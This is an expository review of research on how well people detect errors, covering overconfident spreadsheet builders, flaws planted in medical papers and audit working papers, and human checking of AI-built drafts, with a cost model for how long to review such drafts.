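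The 80 participants were business students who had taken two courses involving spreadsheets. They built a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers, 35 of them alone and 45 in groups of three. Afterwards, each student estimated the chance that the spreadsheet contained an error.

| | Working alone | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for their own spreadsheet | 18% | 13% |
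| Median estimate for their own spreadsheet | 10% | 5% |
| Average estimate for others working the same way | 22% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets that had an error | 86% | 27% |

All 35 students who worked alone gave an estimate below 86%. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who got it right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

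The groups' estimates were closer to the truth because the groups made fewer errors, not because they were less confident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, in which people's accuracy falls a lot as a task gets harder but their confidence falls only a little. The evidence that groups were overconfident is also weaker than it looks in the table. There were only 15 groups, and four made an error. If the true chance of an error had been 13%, as the students thought, four or more groups would still have made one about one time in eight.

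Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers often confuse overestimating one's own performance with ranking oneself above other people. The students who worked alone greatly overestimated their performance but ranked themselves only slightly above the others, at 18% against 22%. In Panko's next experiment, students thought they were more likely than others to make an error, yet they were still overconfident. A reviewer can therefore be modest compared with colleagues and still greatly overestimate how well they will check.

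### Warning authors about other people's errors

In the second experiment, Panko tested whether a warning would make people less confident and more accurate. Students built a slightly harder version of the income forecast and the bid for the wall. Before they started, 28 students read in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors in the forecast and 40% in the bid. Another 27 received no warning. Everyone estimated their chance of making an error before and after building each spreadsheet.

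| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: estimate before building | 40% | 60% |
| Forecast: estimate after building | 30% | 52% |
| Forecast: spreadsheets with an error | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: estimate before building | 34% | 53% |
| Wall: estimate after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: spreadsheets with an error | 52% | 46% |

The warning clearly lowered confidence at the start. Averaged over both tasks, the warned students expected an error in 56% of their spreadsheets, and 57% had one. This accuracy is unsurprising, since the warning had practically given them the answer. By the time they had finished, their average estimate had fallen to 43% and was no longer reliably different from that of the other students.

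Panko suggests that people become more confident as they build a spreadsheet because they catch and correct some of their errors. Some of this increase could be reasonable, since someone who has finished a task knows more about how it went. But the finished spreadsheets contained more errors than their builders thought, so the builders' confidence had risen too much.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Seven of the 28 warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27. Panko reports a 4% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap in the expected direction (misprinted in the text as 40%). An exact calculation, which is better for such small numbers, gives 8%. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, Panko later called the reduction in errors minimal. He also cites a 2002 experiment by Goo, in which feedback somewhat reduced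 overconfidence but did not significantly reduce errors.

### What reviewers think they have found

Very few studies have asked reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. In his 1999 experiment, Panko observed that students were overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet alone. This is the most direct evidence on the confidence of spreadsheet reviewers, but it comes from a single group of 60 students.

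The wall task offers some indirect evidence from students who checked their own work. Of the 16 who failed to correct a wrong model, most changed nothing, and one began with two errors and ended with three. In a questionnaire, students with wrong models were about as confident in their accuracy as those with correct ones. Of the 36 questions Panko asked that might have distinguished the two groups, only three did, and about two would be expected to by chance.

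The best measurements come from software, and they are more favourable to reviewers. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) studied 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. After a lesson on inspection, each developer used a checklist to look for defects in a program of 375 to 666 lines. Each program had 8 to 11 known defects, most of them seeded. The developers then estimated what percentage of the defects they had found.

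Such an estimate implies a total:

estimated total = defects found / estimated share found

Suppose a developer finds 6 of a program's 10 defects and estimates the total from the percentage they think they found. If they think they found 60%, their estimate is 10, which is right. If they think they found 80%, their estimate is 7.5, which is 25% too low, and they expect one or two defects to remain when there are four. If they think they found 50%, their estimate is 12, which is 20% too high.

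The median error in these totals was zero, so the developers as a group were neither overconfident nor underconfident. But the middle half of the errors ran from 25% too low to 21% too high, and one developer's total was several times too high, so a single reviewer's estimate is unreliable. Developers with more experience of the programming language or the type of software did not give more accurate estimates.

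El Emam and colleagues also cite a 1985 study by Selby in which people read through programs and then estimated the share of faults they had found. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the true shares, so people who had found a larger share tended to give higher estimates. The correlation doesn't measure whether they all guessed too high.

The developers may have done better than Panko's students because they were asked a different question. Estimating what share of the defects they had found required them to think about the ones they had missed, which doesn't happen when people are asked whether the work is correct. The developers had also just had a lesson on inspection, and they had no reason to make their work look better than it was. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that a team behind schedule might exaggerate its estimate to pass the work on, and they suggest holding estimators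 accountable for the quality of the document. The true totals included only defects that somebody had planted or noticed. If the programs contained others, the developers had found a smaller share than the study reported.

Auditors look less well calibrated than the Bosch developers. People are *well calibrated* if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) describes an experiment in which auditors reviewed working papers, the records of what an audit team checked and found. The auditors were overconfident in their judgements about errors, and senior auditors were no better calibrated than junior staff for either simple or conceptual errors.

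The person who signs off often relies on someone else's review, so how well they can judge their reviewers also matters. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked audit partners to predict which members of an audit team would detect particular errors. They compared the predictions with the errors that managers and seniors, who rank below managers, had found in working papers with seeded errors. The partners expected their subordinates to find significantly more errors than they did.

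The partners' predictions were more accurate for managers than for seniors, and for mechanical errors than for conceptual ones. They were no more accurate for frequent or important errors than for less frequent or less important ones. A partner's confidence in a review is therefore least reliable for conceptual errors, which resemble the planning errors that spreadsheet reviewers often miss.

### Why confidence persists

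Reviewers never see the errors they miss, so finding six errors in a workbook looks like the same evidence of skill whether the workbook contained seven or twenty. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko argues that people are proud of the errors they fix and have no idea how many remain.

Catching errors can make people more careless. Panko cites a ship-handling study by Habberley, Shaddick and Taylor, in which skilled officers on a simulated bridge regularly steered dangerously close to other ships. When they managed to avoid a collision, they became more confident in their skill. Similarly, an author who catches a few errors while building a spreadsheet may conclude that it needs no separate review.

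Skipping a check also rewards people immediately, because they finish sooner. The penalty is uncertain and may come months later or fall on someone else. In an unpublished study, developers who were asked whether their spreadsheets contained errors often replied that they didn't see how errors were possible after so much testing. Panko reports that most of them thought it would be crazy to spend 20% to 40% of their time on testing, which is roughly what he recommends.

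Panko has since questioned whether overconfidence is the right explanation. He suggests that people have *risk blindness*, meaning that they don't notice most of their errors as they make them. A quick wrong answer feels the same as a quick right one. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, without noticing that the correct answer is five.

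The two explanations call for different remedies. Urging people to be humble might help if they have an inflated opinion of themselves, but it won't help much if they lack information about their errors. In that case, somebody has to show them what they missed. The developers in the unpublished study acknowledged that everyone makes mistakes, but they had no sign of one in the spreadsheet in front of them.

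### Experience and feedback

Panko cites Shanteau's review of many kinds of expert, which found good calibration mainly in fields where people regularly learn in detail what they got wrong. Expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and analyse it, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see as many cards but have no reason to study the outcomes, and they judge the odds at blackjack no better than lay people.

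Weather forecasters are another well-calibrated group. *Individual differences in overconfidence* attributes this to prompt feedback, since forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. It also cites a 2022 study by Niu and Harvey in which feedback on a forecasting task reduced overconfidence, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped.

Spreadsheet reviewers are more like the blackjack dealers. A reviewer may check hundreds of workbooks and return a list of errors each time. If a missed error comes to light at all, the author or a client probably finds it, and they may not think to tell the reviewer. After ten years, the reviewer has had a lot of practice but has almost no information about what share of errors they catch.

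Software companies do more to provide such information, through the reports in Fagan's procedure and the records that programmers keep in the Personal Software Process. Panko writes that these records usually shock the programmers. He gives a similar example from driving. Researchers feared that drivers would hit the wrong pedal too rarely to study, but found that it happened about once an hour.

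Feedback can be useful even if it doesn't improve detection. Goo's participants became less overconfident without making significantly fewer errors. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that they find 60% of errors may go on finding 60%, but they would know that finding no errors doesn't show that a workbook is correct, and that the workbook needs a second reviewer.

### Expecting errors to be rare

People's beliefs about how common errors are can be inconsistent. In his second experiment, Panko also asked the students how likely they were to make an error in a single cell. Their average answer was 12.5%, several times the usual rate of 1% to 5%. At that rate, the 25-cell wall task would contain an error 96% of the time and the 42-cell forecast more than 99% of the time. Yet even the warned students put their chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at 60% or less. They overestimated the chance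 of an error in a single cell but failed to see how quickly small chances add up across many cells.

Readers seem to make the same mistake about other people's work. Panko cites a 1996 experiment in which Reithel, Nichols and Robinson showed people short and long spreadsheets, some formatted well and some poorly. People trusted the long, well-formatted spreadsheet much more than the other three, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. Good formatting may stop readers from questioning a spreadsheet that is too big to check easily. Neatly presented drafts from AI systems carry the same risk.

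An expectation that errors are rare can change how a reviewer treats a suspicious formula. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, describes this as a threshold. A reviewer who wants to keep the cost of mistakes low should report a formula if what they see is at least *k* times as likely from a wrong formula as from a correct one, where

*k* = ((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

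If half of all formulas are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold *k* is 1, and the reviewer should report anything that looks more wrong than right. If 2% are wrong, *k* rises to 49. A reviewer who believes that only 0.1% are wrong has a *k* of 999 and will dismiss nearly everything. But if a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when checking a suspicion takes a minute, *k* at 2% falls back to 1.

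The theory therefore predicts that incentives can make up for the rarity of errors. Klein, Goodhue and Davis used the theory in 1997 to study how people detect errors in data. In two laboratory experiments, they found that explicit goals and incentives could change how well people detected errors, and they concluded that people are not inevitably poor at detecting them. Telling people to look for errors made no significant difference in Ricketts's study, but his participants had little to check the figures against, so extra effort could achieve less.

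The clearest evidence that people miss things more often when they are rare comes from visual search. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People gave up on each image sooner when tools were rare.

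Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used harder luggage images and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

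The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

These percentages don't carry over directly to spreadsheets. A tool in a luggage image is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, but a reviewer can look right at a wrong formula and not recognize the error, and rarity doesn't cause that kind of miss. Reviewers also usually have minutes for a formula instead of seconds, and they can return to it later.

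The tendency to give up early is more likely to carry over, because reviewers also decide how long to look. Seeded-error experiments may therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers find at work. Panko's spreadsheet had eight errors in about 20 distinct formulas, so his students came across errors often, while a reviewer of a real workbook may read 50 formulas to find one error. If rarity reduced detection by the same proportion as it did among the radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, a reviewer who finds 60% of errors in an experiment would find about 48% at work.

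Spreadsheet experiments show no clear effect of this kind. When spreadsheets had about two errors or fewer, as in Galletta and colleagues' 1993 experiment and Aurigemma and Panko's, detection rates were within the range of those from experiments with eight errors. But these studies differed in many other ways, and all the participants were taking part in research on finding errors, so they had reason to expect some. No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same workbook with many errors in one condition and very few in another.

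Visual search research also suggests a remedy. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. A firm could try something similar by planting errors in the workbooks its reviewers check, then telling them which ones they missed.

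## Seeded errors in documents

Reviewers miss many errors in written documents too. Researchers have planted errors in ordinary text, scientific papers and audit records, and the share that people find ranges from about nine in ten to about one in four. Much of this variation depends on how much a reader has to understand to recognise the error. Anyone who can spell can see that "ther" is wrong, but it takes some knowledge of research methods to see that a medical trial assigned patients to treatments in a biased way.

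### Spelling and grammar

Proofreading for spelling is one of the easiest forms of inspection, because the reader can compare each word with a fixed standard. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko says people detect 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form another real word, such as "love" for "live". The second kind is harder to catch because the reader has to notice that the word doesn't fit the sentence. Panko says people find far fewer grammatical errors, but he gives no figure.

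In 2016 Panko gave lower detection rates, 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones, based on data on his website. He did not define the two groups, so the "simple" errors may include some that form real words. The later figures may also cover different experiments from the earlier ones. The detection rate fell by a similar amount from easier to harder errors in both summaries, by 15 points in the later one and 15 to 25 in the earlier one.

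Panko reports that error detection rates fall steeply as words get longer and text gets more complex. This resembles his own finding that students missed more errors in longer formulas.

Spelling checkers now mark most misspellings that don't form a word, so human readers should have few of these left to find. For the remaining errors, a detection rate of 70% is a better guide than 90%. Panko estimates that writers get 95% to 98% of their sentences right, so a 200-sentence report would have 4 to 10 faulty ones. A proofreader who found 70% of them would miss between one and three.

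Panko uses proofreading rates to support the spreadsheet experiments. He argues that a result deserves more trust when different methods and fields agree, and he describes the 50% to 60% of errors that people find in spreadsheets as consistent with proofreading. The match is loose, because people find misspellings that aren't real words much more often than wrong formulas, and only the rates for harder proofreading errors come close. Proofreading therefore supports the general pattern that people find fewer errors when recognising them takes more thought, but it doesn't confirm any particular rate for spreadsheets.

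### Contradictions within a document

Some errors are hard to find even though they take little knowledge to understand. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed an average of 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. A discrepancy is a pair of statements or results that cannot both be true, such as a patient count of 120 in a paper's summary and 112 in a table.

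A reader needs no medical training to spot the mismatch between 120 and 112, but has to remember the first number when reaching the second, or go back and compare them. This is difficult because the numbers may be several pages apart and each looks reasonable in its place. Spreadsheet reviewers have more help, because a formula shows which cells it depends on.

The discrepancies were natural errors, but all 39 came from a single article, and few articles have that many. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many contradictions readers find in general.

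### Flaws in scientific papers

Scientific journals usually ask a few researchers in a paper's field to comment on it and recommend whether to publish it. Medical journals have tested these *peer reviewers* by sending them papers with deliberate flaws.

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) reports an experiment at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses (25%). Nobody noted more than five, and 16% noted none.

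The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to detection. Group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, and one group did not know it was in a study. The result for signatures is relevant to sign-off because it suggests that signing a review doesn't by itself make the reviewer find more. However, a peer reviewer who signs a report risks some embarrassment at most, while an accountant who approves a set of accounts may be legally responsible for them.

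In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a drug trial with ten major and 13 minor flaws. Of the 262 reviewers, 203 replied, which is the number of reviewers given by the medical blog KevinMD (2013). Those who replied found about a third of the major flaws. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% did not realise that the results did not support the invented report's conclusions.

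The largest experiment, also at the BMJ, involved about 600 reviewers (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). The researchers chose three published reports of randomised controlled trials that compared ways of organising clinical work, a topic most medical reviewers could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor flaws to each paper. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper.

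| Experiment | Major flaws planted | Found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 8 (all weaknesses) | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

The averages for the second and third papers are probably slightly higher than they would have been if every reviewer had continued, because weaker reviewers were more likely to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found 2.11 of its major flaws, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of these assumed the work must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

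In all three papers, the flaw that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning participants that doesn't leave the choice to chance. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Medical researchers learn to ask how a trial assigned its participants, so most know to look for this flaw. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss flaws concerning the study's context, which are harder to spot because the reviewer has to compare the paper with what is already known about the subject.

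A paper's conclusion can also affect how many flaws reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers from two journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Those who received the no-difference version found more errors and gave the methods lower scores. Reviewers may be similarly lenient with a forecast that shows a hoped-for profit.

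### Training peer reviewers

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised trial. The reviewers checked the first paper before the training. They received the second two to three months after it and the third about six months later.

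| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flaws found in the second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major flaws found in the third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine flaws. On the third, the advantage fell to about half a flaw and was no longer statistically significant. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared. But the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more than the trained ones, perhaps because they had gained practice or the weaker ones had dropped out, so some benefit may have lasted. Even so, the best group missed more than 60% of the major flaws.

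About four in five of the reviewers who answered in each training group thought the training would improve their reviews. Editors scored the reviews from 1 to 5, and on the second paper the self-taught group scored only 0.29 higher than the untrained group. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference would have to reach 0.4 to matter to an editor. On the third paper there was no reliable difference.

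Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research, similarly concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. Porter and Votta's checklist made no difference for software teams either.

It is less clear whether longer education or more experience helps. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in statistics and epidemiology to better reviews. But KevinMD describes a 2007 analysis of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers in which none of this training, experience or academic rank predicted better reviews, though younger reviewers tended to write stronger ones. Both findings are about overall review quality, which depends on more than the number of errors a review lists, and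 neither comes from an experiment.

### Judging a paper or listing its errors

Journals ask peer reviewers to judge whether a paper is worth publishing and to suggest improvements, not to find every error. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop, so a short list of errors may reflect the task as well as the reviewer's ability.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. Even if all three were among the planted errors, her score would have been 38%, although she had reached the right verdict and might have found more.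 Greenhalgh believes that many reviewers would have done the same, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study.

But stopping early can't explain all of the missed flaws. Nearly a third of the BMJ reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first of Schroter and colleagues' papers. They had less reason to cut their reviews short than those who rejected it, yet they found fewer flaws. The 16% who noted none of Godlee's eight weaknesses had not stopped because they had found enough of them. Training also raised the number of flaws that reviewers reported without increasing the time they spent, which suggests that some had not known what to look for. Part of that gain could have come from reporting more of what they noticed, since they also learned what editors want.

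The journal experiments therefore probably underestimate how many flaws the same people could find if asked to list them all. Measuring the difference would require giving the same paper to two groups of reviewers, one with the usual request and one with instructions to list every error. For the same reason, these rates are not directly comparable with the 50% to 72% in the main spreadsheet experiments, where finding errors was the whole task, or with the 71% that the best AI system found in Litvak's psychology papers.

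The low detection rates may still be a good guide to how well some kinds of sign-off catch errors. A manager who approves a report is often in the position of a peer reviewer, deciding whether it is good enough to use. Finding a small share of the flaws may be enough to reject a very poor document. More than three quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second BMJ paper, although on average they found fewer than a quarter of its major flaws.

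A good document with one serious error is harder to judge. A reviewer who finds 30% of major flaws has a 70% chance of missing that error, and would then have no reason to reject the document. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss the error 34% of the time, and more often if it is hard for most people to find.

### Review by rank in audit firms

Auditors have a more direct duty to find errors. In a typical audit, a senior reviews the working papers that junior staff prepare, and a manager then reviews them before a partner signs the opinion. Of the experiments on review, those that study this process come closest to how many companies approve important work.

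Researchers have seeded audit working papers with mechanical errors, such as a wrong total, and conceptual errors, such as relying on a test that can't support the auditor's conclusion.

In *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (1994), Ramsay found that managers were better at finding conceptual errors, while seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. Managers spend more of their time on questions of judgement and may assume that someone below them has already checked the arithmetic.

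*Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) studied seniors and managers who specialised in different industries. Teams of a senior and a manager found more of the seeded errors when the client belonged to their own industry. This agrees with the spreadsheet experiment in which accountants found more accounting errors than students did. It also means a firm can't judge a review by the reviewer's rank alone, since an experienced manager may know little about a client's business.

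How much a manager's review adds depends on how much the two ranks differ. Suppose that half of the errors are mechanical and half are conceptual. Seniors are better at the first kind and managers are equally better at the second, so each reviewer alone finds 50% overall. If they miss errors independently, two reviewers find the following shares:

| Detection rate for stronger kind / weaker kind | Two seniors | A senior and a manager |
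|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 74% | 76% |
| 70% / 30% | 71% | 79% |
| 80% / 20% | 66% | 84% |

These rates are invented, but they show when rank matters. If seniors and managers differ only a little, a second senior is almost as useful as a manager. If they differ a lot, two seniors find nearly all of the mechanical errors but miss most of the conceptual ones. In the last row, two seniors find 36% of the conceptual errors, while a senior and a manager find 84%.

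The calculation treats the two reviews as independent, which they usually aren't. The manager sees papers that a senior has already corrected and approved, and may read them less carefully. A manager who knows that the senior is good at arithmetic can reasonably spend more time on the auditor's reasoning. But if the manager also relies on the senior to catch conceptual errors, the second review loses much of its benefit. The partner who signs last faces the same risk, since the partners in Messier and colleagues' experiment overestimated how many errors their managers and seniors would find.

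## Reviewing drafts written by AI

When an AI agent builds a workbook, the person who would once have built it has to review formulas they didn't write. No published experiment seems to have measured how well people do this by giving them agent-built workbooks with a known set of errors. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people working with spreadsheet agents, experts checking other kinds of AI output, and people searching a spreadsheet with an automatic error finder.

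### Working with a spreadsheet agent

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, compared two ways of supervising an agent in Excel. Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals each did one task with each of two versions of the agent. One task was to calculate expected revenue from probabilities on another worksheet. The ordinary version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The other version, PISTA, stopped after each step, showed the formula and the cells it had used, and let the participant correct that step before it went on.

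Participants noticed an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the ordinary agent. That is a small difference for 16 people, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. The study had no seeded errors, so it gives no detection rate. The finished spreadsheets met 53% of the task's requirements with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. Participants may have noticed some of the remaining faults without managing to fix them, so these figures don't show how many errors they missed.

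Sabouri and colleagues conclude, mainly from interviews with participants, that people who follow an AI agent's work step by step catch errors they would miss in a finished spreadsheet. There is stronger evidence that following the steps helped participants understand the work. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made 4.4 relevant points on average with PISTA, the step-by-step agent, and 2.9 with the ordinary agent. Understanding the calculation should help reviewers spot planning errors, but it can also make them less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly.

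*TableTalk* (2025) describes a similar study in which people built spreadsheets with one of two AI tools. They did very little testing with either, and evaluators later found wrong formulas in spreadsheets from both.

People describe their own checking habits more favourably. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other online sources. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, 69% said they double-checked AI calculations by hand. These answers don't show how carefully people check or what they find. Online sources can confirm a tax rate, but not a formula in a company's own forecast.

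### Planted errors in AI ratings

One experiment measured how often people caught errors planted in AI output, though the output was ratings of teaching videos rather than a spreadsheet. *EduPanel* (2026) presents the system of three AI agents that produced the ratings. Experts saw the ratings, some with planted errors, and scored how much they agreed with each. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, noticing 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four.

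The 44% figure is below most results for small spreadsheets, but it doesn't show that people check AI output less well than human work. Judging a lesson is harder than checking a sum, and no group rated the same output believing a person had produced it. The experts could also compare the system's ratings with their own, whereas someone checking a forecast usually has no second answer to compare it with.

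At these two rates, a smaller share of a reviewer's objections will be right as an AI system improves. If 20% of its ratings are wrong, 100 ratings contain 20 errors. The experts would catch about nine of them and object to eight correct ratings, so about half of their objections would be right. If only 5% are wrong, they would catch about two errors and object to nine or ten correct ratings, so fewer than one objection in five would be right. A reviewer who keeps finding that the AI was correct may reasonably start to object less.

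### When a tool marks some of the errors

The best evidence on over-reliance in spreadsheet review comes from a randomized experiment with an unaided comparison group. For *Spreadsheet Debugging* (2021), Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues recruited 59 people online to find the errors in a cost estimate for an energy project. The spreadsheet came from the Enron collection and had 50 formulas, 12 of them distinct. It already contained one error, and the researchers added eight more.

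Some participants had SmellChecker, a tool that uses machine learning to highlight suspicious formulas. The researchers arranged the errors and settings so that the tool highlighted four of the nine errors and no correct cells. A third group had the same tool with two warnings. Before they started, they had to tick a box confirming that they would not rely only on the tool. When they clicked to finish, a message reminded them that the tool might have missed errors.

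| | No tool | Tool | Tool with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Errors found, out of nine | 5.60 (62%) | 4.05 (45%) | 6.26 (70%) |
| False alarms | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Minutes spent | 11.3 | 6.4 | 10.9 |

People with the tool alone found fewer errors than people without it. Nearly all of them reported the four highlighted errors and stopped. Each of the 20 had five other errors to find, 100 in total, but together they marked only nine formulas that the tool had not highlighted. They were still confident that it had helped them find every error, and they rated the task easier than the other groups did.

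Lijo proposes measuring this trade-off by dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. In this experiment the tool saved 4.9 minutes and let through 1.55 more errors, or about three minutes saved per extra error. Using it without warnings was therefore worthwhile only if a missed error takes less than about three minutes to deal with later. The tool also spared people about two false alarms each, which would raise the figure by a minute or two.

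The warnings worked, and 57% of the group that received them went back to the spreadsheet after the final one. The user manual had already warned everyone with the tool that it might miss errors, but this had little or no effect, so the timing of a warning seems to matter. The group with warnings raised more false alarms than people without the tool, but this difference disappeared among participants with over a year of Excel experience.

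Even with warnings, the tool was not clearly better than no tool, since the gap between 6.26 and 5.60 could easily be due to chance. The lack of a clear benefit is partly because Mukhtar and colleagues chose errors that the tool would miss. The tool might catch a larger share in ordinary use, and people who would otherwise barely look at a spreadsheet might gain more from it than people who have agreed to search for errors.

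SmellChecker points out errors in a spreadsheet a person built, whereas an agent builds the spreadsheet itself. But agents often summarize the changes they made or the assumptions they are unsure of. Like SmellChecker's warnings, such a summary directs reviewers to particular items, and it could draw their attention away from everything it leaves out.

An experiment with management consultants is closer to a test of reviewing AI drafts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the consultants a task chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. According to Lijo, consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. Those who also got an overview of how to write prompts were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes.

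AI help doesn't always have this effect. Lijo also lists a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than doctors without it and scored higher on reasoning. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or had little reason to care about a wrong answer in an experiment. Lijo points out that the published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

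### When checking is worth the time

Lijo's model shows how a reviewer's opinion of an AI system should affect the time they spend on its drafts. It uses four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the draft contains an error
- *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair the error
- *c* is the number of minutes it costs later, often to someone else, if nobody finds it.

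If *s* is the chance that a check of *V* minutes finds an error that is there, the expected cost of the check, repairs and missed errors is

*V* + *q*(*sR* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

Each error that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes instead of *c*, which saves *c* − *R*. Under the search formula, the chance of finding an error in the first minute is about *q*/*k*, so that minute saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. Checking pays only if this is more than the one minute it takes, which means

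*q* > *k* / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and a missed error takes up ten hours, or 600 minutes. Using the drafts unchecked therefore takes less time on average if fewer than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of them contain an error.

When the chance of an error in the draft is above the threshold, the reviewer should check until the chance that an unfound error remains falls to the threshold, since checking beyond that point isn't worthwhile. The check takes *k* × ln(*q*/threshold) minutes, where *q* is the chance of an error before review and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review, whether the AI made errors in 2% of them or 30%. A better AI system therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

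Now suppose that the reviewer believes errors are ten times rarer than they are. They stop when they think the remaining chance has reached 0.85%, but it is really ten times higher:

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking, right belief | Errors that escape | Minutes of checking, belief ten times too low | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 0 | 2% |
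| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |

In the last two rows, the overconfident reviewer saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but lets errors escape in another 7.6% of drafts. Each of those drafts loses the organisation a net 590 minutes, which averages 45 minutes across all drafts, so the organisation loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall. It is better to be too suspicious, because a reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes per draft.

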